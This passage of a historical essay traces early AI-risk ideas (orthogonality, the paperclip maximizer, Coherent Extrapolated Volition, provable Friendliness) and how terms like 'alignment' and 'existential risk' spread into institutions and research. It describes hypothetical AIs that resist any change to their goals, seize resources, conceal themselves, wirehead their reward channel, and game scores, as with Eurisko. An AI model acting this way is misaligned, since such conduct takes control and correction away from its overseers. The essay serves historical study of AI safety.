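Yudkowsky later put both steps to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which one he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon for him to accept or reject. The part he accepted justifies some caution. The full thesis is much stronger, because it implies that no amount of intelligence will make up for a bad goal.

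Even the full thesis is only about which minds are possible. It doesn't show that anyone is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and according to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips were chosen partly because nobody is likely to. In 2012 Bostrom tried to partly address this by arguing that such simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal in code. It is less clear for a system that learns from huge amounts of human behavior, which might pick up something closer to human values, or a distorted copy of them.

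### Would a superintelligence reconsider?

Many people first object that something so intelligent would notice how foolish its goal is. Henson made a version of this objection on SL4. He suggested that if the AI started thinking about what paperclips are for, it might switch from metal to plastic, branch out into report covers, and then "reconsider the whole business of sticking papers together" and make magnetic media instead.

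Henson's AI moves from paperclips to report covers because report covers hold paper together better. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. To make the switch, Henson's AI must already care about holding paper together, as a person who buys paperclips does. An AI that wants only paperclips has no such purpose. It would know what people use paperclips for, but would use this knowledge only if it helped to make more paperclips.

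In his 2003 paper, Bostrom made the same general argument as Yudkowsky had in 2001, that an AI judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. He gave the example of a friend who really cares about you, and who therefore doesn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

Bostrom limited this argument to minds with a clearly identified top goal. It need not apply to people, who have competing drives that change with their circumstances and may have no top goal, or to an AI with a similar mixture of drives. He therefore recommended building a superintelligence with one explicit top goal, so that a friendly one would stay friendly. The same design would also preserve a mistaken goal, because a paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to protect its goal as a friendly AI would.

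The objection is stronger if there are moral truths that would move any mind that understood them. Yudkowsky had counted on something like this in 1998. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* applies the question to particular machines. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, so the question is whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave differently. Anyone who expects it to must explain how knowledge of a moral truth would come to control the trigger. A moral truth does not create that connection by itself, though some designs might.

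### Two lessons from the same paperclips

In Bostrom's paper, a well-meaning team makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the AI turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. Many retellings simplify this story. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun asks readers to imagine giving an AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible. Researchers now call this a failure of outer alignment, in which the designers choose the wrong goal and the AI pursues it faithfully.

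Yudkowsky described a different failure in a tweet of December 2018, in which the designers lose all control of the AI's goals. The AI ends up with a goal that seems random to people, and the most efficient way to satisfy it is to make tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips, though nobody asked for paperclips. The structures are tiny because the AI can make more of them from the same matter. If each object counts once, an amount of matter M makes M/m objects of mass m, so an AI that can shrink the object to a thousandth of its mass gets a thousand times as many.

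This is closer to a failure of inner alignment, in which a system doesn't acquire the goal that its designers tried to give it. Editors at LessWrong renamed the example "squiggle maximizer" to prevent the simpler reading. For a time LessWrong described inner alignment as the lesson "originally intended", but an editor later changed the wording to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it. The change was right, because in his 2018 account Yudkowsky was recalling something from fifteen years earlier while also claiming to have thought of it first. The account also predates the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", which researchers introduced in 2019.

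Some of his writing from the time supports his later account. In 2001 he described how selecting AIs for playing chess well could leave them with the goal of winning, whatever goals the first AI had. In May 2003, two months after the paperclip post, he warned Hibbard that an AI trained to make people happy might produce quintillions of tiny mannequins. This example is very close to the later account, which has molecules instead of mannequins.

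Yudkowsky's other posts fit less well with the idea of a goal nobody chose. In February 2004 he told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which treats the goal as something the builders choose. The remark was a quick joke, but it is his fullest surviving use of the example from these two years. His March 2003 post does not explain how the AI got its goal. In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that would be extremely effective, hostile and not conscious. AIXI-tl seeks a reward that its designers specify, so it is a poor illustration of a goal nobody chose. His point seems to have been that an AI could replace humanity and be worth nothing, much as Drexler had said of gray goo.

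His memory is therefore decent evidence that he was worried about losing control of an AI's goals in 2003, but it isn't evidence that readers at the time understood the paperclip example that way. Bostrom's text is public and has a known date, and its readers would have learned to be careful about which goal to give an AI.

### Whose wishes?

Neither reading of the example shows which goal would be good enough. Bostrom's 2003 paper suggested "philanthropy" as the top goal, with a significant share of the benefits for every human and probably for many other sentient creatures. He left open how to define philanthropy or divide the benefits. He also warned against an AI that serves only its creators, and against a "false utopia" that might seem desirable now but in which people would have permanently lost something essential. Despite these risks, he repeated his earlier advice to build superintelligence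 soon, "with great care".

In October 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) joked about the same difficulty in *HUMOR*, which offered players of a role-playing game a "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table". A player whose attempt to build a Friendly AI goes badly wrong rolls three ten-sided dice and looks up the result among 28 entries. The two most likely results, at 7.5% each, are an AI that explodes and one that announces a transformation of the Earth, after which nothing seems to happen. None of the entries mentions paperclips, which suggests that the example was not yet the standard picture of AI disaster.

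Several of the other entries are failed answers to the question of whose wishes an AI should follow:

- It obeys the will of the majority, but counts animals, plants and complex machines as voters.
- It picks one person by fair lottery to rule the world, with infants included in the draw.
- It gives everyone full control of the system at once, and a war begins.
- It carefully carries out, in spirit as well as letter, any request that a majority of the United Nations General Assembly approves.

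The AI in the last entry does exactly what its designers intended, but Yudkowsky still listed the case as a disaster because he did not trust the people giving the orders.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky gave his serious answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written in May 2004. "Volition" here means what a person would want if they understood the situation better. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Someone trying to help could hand him box B, let him look inside both, or let him make the mistake and learn from it.

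The proposal applies this to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would keep track of how uncertain each prediction was, how far a person's extrapolated wishes contradicted each other, and how hard it would be to explain them to that person today. It would act only where many people's predicted wishes strongly agreed and few people strongly objected, and it would give objections more weight than support. Yudkowsky called this procedure an "initial dynamic", meaning that the AI would start with it but replace it if people's extrapolated wishes were for some other arrangement.

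Much of this had precedents on the lists and in Bostrom's work. In June 2002, a critic of the Sysop told the Extropians list that absolute enforcement was intrinsically evil. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?* that if the argument could persuade other human minds, his job was to build an AI able to judge its force. In 2003, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence how people would evaluate an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with more memory and better intelligence. Bostrom meant this as a question for an AI that already had good goals, whereas Yudkowsky made answering it, and acting on the answer, the AI's goal.

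Yudkowsky did not want a few programmers to fix their own moral opinions forever, since an AI built that way in 1800 might have preserved slavery. He also wanted no one to have a reason to fight over the first AI, because every group's AI would consult the same humanity. His proposal filled a gap in his argument with Hibbard, where he had said that a true Friendly AI would represent the whole species but had not explained how.

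The plan assumes that people's values would improve, and would tend to agree, if they thought for longer. Yudkowsky defended part of this assumption in an interview in the institute's first bulletin, which its new director circulated that month (Emerson 2004, in *The SIAI Voice*). He argued that anyone who sees Gandhi as an ideal, and not just as a man with strange goals, already shares Gandhi's moral framework but is less advanced within it. This works for people who admire Gandhi, but others admire conquerors and may also see them as an ideal to grow into. If the two groups would move further apart the longer they thought, the AI would find little agreement to act on.

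Hibbard's complaint about consent also still applies, and people could not easily check the AI's prediction of what they would want, because it concerns people wiser than they are. In one entry in the joke table, the AI's imagined people turn out to be conscious and die whenever it stops thinking about them. This points to a further problem, since an AI might have to imagine billions of people in enough detail to make them conscious in order to predict accurately what they would want.

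Yudkowsky himself had reservations about the document. He wrote that it should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have "an unexpected insight", and he did regard it as obsolete soon afterwards. He considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and veto it but not change it. He also warned readers that arguing about what an AI should want is fun and would distract them from the technical work. He thought the hardest part was finding any way to specify a goal that would not automatically kill everyone, rather than choosing something good to do.

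### The demand for a technical definition

In the May 2004 bulletin, the institute called *Creating Friendly AI* an "informal precursor" to a formal theory on which it said it had made strong progress. Emerson said the institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until somebody had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. At the time, the institute had two confirmed members for its programming team and was raising money to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

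Eight months later Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, told SL4 what such a proof would have to cover. He defined Friendliness as an invariant, a property that provably stays true however often an AI rewrites itself. Ordinary reliability would not be enough. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goals. After a thousand rewrites the chance that they are intact is

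0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and after ten thousand it is below 0.01%. He therefore wanted the AI to prove that its own code keeps the property. He accepted that hardware can fail, but thought engineers could calculate those risks, as Drexler had done for a molecular computer part with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴.

A proof about an AI's behavior can still guarantee the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagined a self-improving version of Hutter's AIXI that provably always maximizes its "reward channel", which its designers intend to mean a green button they press when they are pleased. The AI could wirehead by redefining the channel as an internal counter and continually increasing it, and the theorem would remain true. If the AI kept to the original meaning, it would act much like the paperclip maximizer, reorganizing everything within its reach to keep the reward high, without regard for human lives.

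He divided the work into four problems:

1. Find a class of invariants that a self-improving AI can provably keep to.
2. Given one of them, build an AI that proves it will follow it.
3. Find a reliable way to turn a human intention, such as "implement the collective volition of humankind", into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Extrapolated volition is an answer only to the last of these. For the third, he wanted the AI to examine the whole process that had led to its creation, including its programmers' fallible reasoning, and report anything that a human would call a mistake. He hoped for about 90% confidence in this part, far less than for the transistors, and said he was still trying to work out how to do it. He had added a demand for proof to his old idea of treating the programmers' words as evidence of what they meant, which made the gaps in the theory easier to see but did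 not fill them.

### The example and the catalogue of 2001

| Entry in *Creating Friendly AI* | Place in the paperclip example |
|---|---|
| Wrong supergoal | The cause of the disaster |
| Convergent subgoals | The AI takes everyone's atoms and resists any change to its goal |
| Non-malicious mistakes and autonomic blindness | None, because the AI makes no errors by its own standards |
| Wireheading | None, because the AI wants real paperclips and not a high count |
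| Concealment | Not needed if the AI is already too strong to stop |
| Goals acquired through evolution | Only in Yudkowsky's later reading, where training could play the same part |

The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe of 2001 already contained the first two rows. But people want mathematical proofs, so it is easy to blame the person who asked for one. Hardly anyone cares about paperclips, so it is much harder to imagine that an AI making them has some higher purpose, or that enough intelligence would reveal one.

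The example leaves out much of what an engineer could have used in 2001, such as checks on small decisions, locked code and records of the AI's reasoning. Those precautions are for an AI that is still weak or confused, unlike the paperclip maximizer. The example also makes a bad goal look absurd, but the goals people are likely to choose will look sensible. Bostrom's "false utopia", which comes immediately after the paperclip factories in his paper, is probably the more realistic warning, but it gives readers no object to picture, and far fewer people have heard of it.

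## After 2004: how the vocabulary entered institutions and research agendas

By 2026 a British government program was funding work on "alignment", a research center at Cambridge had "existential risk" in its name, and headlines about talks between the United States and China included the phrase "super intelligence". The vocabulary had clearly spread, but it is harder to tell whether it influenced anyone's work, because researchers might have taken up the same problems under other names. One way to check is to see whether people's work changed when they changed a term, as it should have if the term had influenced them. Another is to see whether people who never encountered the term ended up working on the same things.

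### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and was drafting a technical research agenda the next year. Its staff wanted to replace the term "Friendly AI", as did Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Neither the staff nor Russell liked Bostrom's term, "the control problem". Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalled in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell suggested "alignment" in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. MIRI's drafts changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November.

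Russell's phrase was "value alignment". MIRI dropped "value" because it didn't want people to think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. Bensinger also worried that readers would take the phrase to mean a compromise between human and machine values.

MIRI's switch from "Friendly AI" took at most four weeks and, by Bensinger's account, concerned only the name. The same people went on writing the same agenda. The new term wasn't much clearer, because Russell and MIRI later found that they had understood "Friendly AI" differently, and that confusion carried over.

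A LessWrong post, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, dates the later spread.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Russell writes of "the value alignment problem" in an essay |
| 2015 | Yudkowsky adopts "alignment" |
| 2016 | The researcher Paul Christiano uses it, but still prefers "AI control" for stopping systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing |
| April 2018 | Rohin Shah uses it for a research newsletter |
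| July 2018 | The Alignment Forum opens |
| April 2020 | Wikipedia's editors replace "motivation control" with "alignment" |
| October 2020 | Brian Christian publishes the book *The Alignment Problem* |

"Alignment" acquired a more ordinary meaning as large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, came into wide use. According to *Scopes of Alignment* (2025), it is now the usual name for the steps between a model's initial training and the safeguards that developers add at the end. Companies typically use it to mean training a model to follow instructions and to be helpful, harmless and honest. The same paper quotes Zachary Lipton's joke that the definition has become broad enough to cover the entire history of technology.

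An engineer can now learn alignment as a set of techniques without hearing of Friendly AI. One textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), traces the idea to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) credits Bostrom's 2014 book with first framing it as a major risk. Neither account starts with the mailing lists. People who know the history still argue about the name. One of them prefers "AGI existential safety" as less ambiguous, in *Don't call it AI alignment*.

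The term has a documented link to public money. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites the Alignment Project, a £15 million program within the UK's AI Security Institute. It also reports that a parliament chose an Anthropic model because the company claimed that its training method made the model value-aligned, although no independent party had evaluated the method. The label probably influenced the parliament's choice, because the buyers had little other information. According to the paper, research on value alignment rarely defines "values", which makes such a claim hard to check.

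### Existential risk as a charter

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, a few years after he defined existential risk, and the institute studied such risks until it closed in 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed in 2012. Grba (2025), whose *Insidious Imaginaries* is a very hostile survey of speculation about AI, still credits Bostrom's 2002 essay with helping to establish the field. The field gained institutions, public attention and technology-industry funding over the first two decades of the century.

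Of the four terms followed here, this one most plausibly shaped what people worked on. Without the category, there is little reason to put people who study asteroids, engineered germs and AI in the same building, or to ask a donor to fund them all together.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the people around these ideas recruit and keep members. They looked at four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper opens with an imaginary but typical student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums.

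The study is good evidence that the vocabulary spreads mostly through people's careers. It can't show what the same students would have done otherwise, because it excludes other communities by design.

The vocabulary is less closely linked to policy texts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known public warning, signed by the leaders of several AI companies, which uses the word "extinction" rather than Bostrom's term. A year later a bipartisan group of US senators included a section called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" in its roadmap for AI policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, takes the section as a sign of the safety community's influence, but the heading is so general that almost anyone worried about AI could have proposed it.

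### Takeoff and the toolmakers

In November 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument they had begun on the Extropians list twelve years earlier, this time on a blog. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which owns tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

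Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

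Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's software made some tasks easier but presumably left the engineers about as clever as before, whereas a seed AI's work would make the AI itself cleverer.

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. If a design depends on a few crucial choices, or if one win makes the next more likely, the leader can pull far ahead. Leaked information and shared standards keep rivals close. The form of life that exists today seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage, which Hanson attributed mainly to leaks. Anyone who feared a single winner should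 therefore want more leaks and sharing.

Hanson called the list "Friendliness Factors", and described an innovation as "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word to describe an AI's goals and behavior, so a mind more powerful than all the others could still be quite Friendly. He suggested the title "Local vs. Global Takeoff", and Hanson apologized and reworded a sentence. Hanson was one of Yudkowsky's best-informed critics, but he was still using the term differently eight years after Yudkowsky had begun defending Friendly AI on the lists.

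The suggested title improved on the older vocabulary, in which "hard" and "soft" takeoff differ only in speed. In a local takeoff, a single project gets far ahead of the rest of the world, and an economist can study what makes that more or less likely. The debate led to at least one technical report, on takeoff dynamics, which Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI in 2013. No grant program or policy text based on the word has turned up.

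### Superintelligence, from a book to a summit

"Superintelligence" was in use on the Extropians list in the 1990s, but most later readers met it in Bostrom's 2014 book. By the mid-2020s the word was also in the name of a company, Safe Superintelligence. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the canon of warnings about AI inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. If so, the warnings helped create a leading competitor in the race to build the technology they warned about.

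The term "superintelligence" reached public campaigns in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The term defines what the signatories want to prohibit, so its vagueness matters a great deal. A regulator would need to know in advance which training run might produce a superintelligence.

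In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue. In November, Voice of America used the abbreviation "SI" in a headline about an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That use is much looser than Bostrom's, because the agreement applies whether or not a military system is superintelligent. The November agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. People now use the word when they talk about diplomacy, but no signed text that depends on it has turned up.

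### One reader's acknowledgements

Jan Leike is one of the few researchers who have left a record of how they came across these ideas. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), he thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with LessWrong readers. He also thanked MIRI for enabling him to run research workshops. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were among six organizations that had supported his travel.

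The introduction explains why this reading was slightly disreputable. He wrote that serious researchers had avoided discussing human-level AI for decades, leaving the subject mostly to crackpots. He then cited Bostrom's 2014 book among works by well-known scientists who had begun to change this.

The thesis is a work of mathematics about how a program should act in an unknown environment when its only guide is a numerical reward. Among other things, it proves that AIXI can behave very badly if it starts from unlucky assumptions about the world. Hutter, who invented AIXI, supervised the work. None of the four terms appears in the thesis's abstract or keywords.

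Leike got reading material, friends and travel money from the online community, but he learned his methods in academic computer science. He later co-led OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, whose name combined two of the four terms, so in his case the technical training came before the vocabulary. This is only one person's case, and it is unusually well documented.

### Was the safety language a disguise?

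Some critics think the vocabulary mattered in a different way, by making an old project look respectable. Gleiberman (2023) makes this case at length in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, and calls the effective altruism movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". The movement looks for the causes where a donated dollar does the most good. Many of its leaders now favor longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a key moral priority because most people who will ever live have not been born.

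On this account, the goals stayed the same while the words changed. "Friendly AI" became "AI safety", and "singularity" became "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. The main evidence that this was planned is a 2002 text in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept government action to keep new technologies safe and fairly distributed.

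The paper also relies on Bostrom's argument about "astronomical waste". Bostrom calculated that colonizing the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. But he concluded that utilitarians should care even more about avoiding an existential disaster, since such a disaster could prevent colonization altogether. Gleiberman reads such warnings as "inoculation", or admitting a project's dangers in advance to protect it from attack.

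The dates don't support the idea that Hughes's advice created the concern with safety. Yudkowsky was already insisting in September 2000 that programmers had to get the first AI right, and Bostrom gave his talk on existential risk in April 2001. Gleiberman's claim about the renaming has better support, since people at MIRI also wanted a name suited to a field that was becoming established. If the warnings were cover for building superintelligence, the people who gave them should still want to build it. That fits Bostrom, who said in 2015 that it would be a "huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence, but not Yudkowsky, who now wants a ban.

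Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the ideas further back. According to the summary of their paper in Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read the writings of people who want to build AGI, followed the financial connections in investigative reporting, and used histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven ideologies, including transhumanism, extropianism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, many of the same members, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes. *The TESCREAL Bundle* on the website of DAIR, Gebru's institute, says that the movement uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

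They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify what people should and should not use it for. This is an ordinary engineering objection, and its strength doesn't depend on what eugenicists wrote about intelligence.

The historical claim is weaker. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that profit drives Microsoft and Google but calls it only part of the explanation. Torres also places people who fear AGI and people who want to speed it up within the same worldview. That shared worldview can't explain why some call for a ban and others race ahead, but it might explain why both groups think AGI is what they should be arguing about.

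### What safety researchers publish

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the common assumption that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases of academic papers for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and finished the search on 1 November 2023. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of risk each addressed.

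The largest of their eight groups covered noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included papers on agents that modify themselves, resist correction or bypass their reward signal, and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Most of what Yudkowsky catalogued in 2001 would therefore belong in the smallest group.

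The search probably exaggerates the contrast. "Robust" is an everyday word in statistics, so many papers would match even if their writers had never heard of AI safety, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did require each paper to state a need for safe AI. They also left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the intellectual heirs of SL4 publish much of their work, as they clearly acknowledge. Their review shows that plenty of research on making AI safe has nothing to do with extinction, but it is much weaker evidence about the community that grew out of the lists.

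Interviews are better evidence about that community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts who were asked a standard set of questions. Takeover by a misaligned AI was the traditional worry, but the experts were more divided than outsiders tend to think.

The result also depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The papers on noisy labels can count as AI safety under this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

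In a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller measured how much AI safety researchers collaborate with researchers in AI ethics, which concentrates on bias and other present harms. They started with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and filtered them with 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model, which left 6,442. In the network of collaborations among these papers' authors, 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

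Roytburg and Miller classified people by their vocabulary, so they showed that people who use the same words tend to work together. Different vocabularies may keep the groups apart, or the groups may have separate vocabularies because they have separate conferences, employers and friendships. The division is also less complete than the headline figure suggests, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both lists.

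### Money, methods and language models

Donors are the most obvious rival explanation for the field's growth. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. That ecosystem needed funding. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records large grants from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and DAIR points to a $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue of "Ideologies of AI"*, argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

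In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave money to many of the field's organizations and individuals. Bankman-Fried's exchange then suddenly went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". This is rough evidence that the field did not depend on this one large donor, though others were still giving.

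The influence of funding is hard to separate from that of vocabulary, because donors fund causes they have read about. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and one of the field's main funders, also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

Researchers' choice of problems depended more on the methods they had than on what the problems were called. In 2005 Yudkowsky asked for a proof that an AI's goals would survive any number of rewrites. Only about 10% of the papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed offered algorithms with proofs, and the proofs typically concerned things like error bounds and constraints. The largest group of papers developed algorithms and tested them on data. The next largest trained simulated agents, mostly with existing techniques for learning from rewards.

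Then language models arrived, and many more people had systems to study. The papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, including a 58% increase in 2024. Over the whole period, they counted 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics. These totals don't show which field was growing faster by the end, but their similarity suggests that both grew mainly because AI did. If the vocabulary of existential risk had driven the growth, safety should have far outgrown ethics. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also attribute part of the growth since 2016 to deep learning.

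Defenders of the old terms argue that the terms lasted because they described real problems. There is decent support for this, since people ran into the same problems in work that owed nothing to the lists or their vocabulary. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener warning in 1960 that machines may "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Lenat's program Eurisko was gaming its own scores by 1983.

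This reply is most convincing for failures that engineers can reproduce, such as reward hacking. But it is better evidence for the problems than for the terms used to describe them, since the term "Failure of Friendliness" fell out of use while the failures continued. Nobody can reproduce an extinction, so the term "existential risk" must have survived partly for other reasons, including the institutes founded to study such risks.

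### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist designer Natasha Vita-More, all veterans of the Extropians list, debated the future of AI online. The fullest account is Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer acknowledges being in the transhumanist camp and thought the debate felt like a revival of the list.

Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He argued that today's models are "black boxes" whose workings nobody can inspect, and that a superintelligence built the same way would kill everyone. Most of his remedies from 2001 would be hard to apply to such a system. Others replied that language models may only be tools for building the next kind of AI, which might be transparent.

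Max More stressed the harm of not using AGI, since everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might help. According to Mindplex, participants other than Yudkowsky spoke of the existential risk of *not* building AI. Bostrom's definition allows this if the failure to build AI is permanent. By then both sides could use the term, which is a reason to doubt that using it leads anyone toward a particular policy.

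They also disagreed about how good safety has to be. Yudkowsky's opponents favored the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's gaps. As a made-up example, if three safeguards each miss one failure in ten and fail independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. But the failures would not be independent if an intelligent opponent were looking for a way through, which is roughly why Yudkowsky wants safety to be perfect. Sandberg had already opposed him on this in the Sysop debate of 2001.

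Yudkowsky, who had rejected relinquishment in 2001, proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that refused to comply. He said he would count it as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war.

The writer for Mindplex wants alignment to be a two-way relationship, in which people and machines trade and make concessions. Lorrey expected something similar in 2000, and Bensinger had hoped to avoid a reading close to this when MIRI dropped "value" from the name. Vita-More said that the four of them were "not aligned", even though they were good people who had known each other for decades.

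When the paperclip maximizer came up, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said that he might have invented it, and they didn't settle who had. Mindplex gives no date for either claim.

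## After 2004: concerns that fell between the categories

The vocabulary that spread after 2004 covered some dangers much better than others. Before 2005, people on or near the lists had described five concerns that didn't belong under "Friendly AI" and fit "existential risk" awkwardly at best. All five have since come back, mostly under new names.

Definitions excluded some of these concerns, and Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to take care of others. It is much harder to show that nobody raised a particular danger at all, because the surviving archives are so large that a subject missing from the best-known papers could still appear in the posts.

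| Concern | Place in Friendly AI | Place in Bostrom's scheme | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition wears away what people value | A problem for a friendly superintelligence to solve | Whimper | Gradual disempowerment, accumulative risk |
| A few people rule through AI | The AI would refuse to help | Shriek, if their values are narrow enough | AI-enabled coups |
| The rich take the gains | Everyone gets an equal share | None, if people can recover | No single name |
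| People mistreat artificial minds | A Sysop would prevent it | None of its own | AI welfare, model welfare |
| Limited software is biased, intrusive or faulty | Outside the subject | None, if people can recover | AI ethics |

### Competition without a villain

The earliest version of the first concern was about space travel. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined "seeds" that settle around stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. He argued that unless somebody can enforce property rights in unclaimed territory, selection will eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, because only those with the highest sustainable average speed will stay near the front. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group averages 50% of the speed of light and another, which stops for leisure, averages 49%. After 100,000 years the faster group is 1,000 light-years ahead,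 and everyone at the frontier belongs to it. Hanson therefore didn't need to know what advanced civilizations want to predict how long colonists would stay at each star and how many seeds they would launch.

In 2002 Bostrom cited this paper as related to his main "whimper" scenario, in which machine minds evolve and lose what people value. He thought a colonization race might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so the only workable protection might be never to start one. By 1 October 2004 he had told SL4 that he had finished an essay on the subject, which had been half-written since 2001.

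In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described two ways a civilization could become richer and more complex while losing everything that makes it worthwhile. In the first, uploaded minds begin to outsource their mental abilities. An upload that rents arithmetic from a specialist firm does its accounts more cheaply than one that keeps the skill itself. The same applies to language, and finally to decisions about the upload's own life. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient competitors. The result might be a society of highly intelligent structures with nobody conscious in it. In the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because humor, love and music no longer help anyone to compete.

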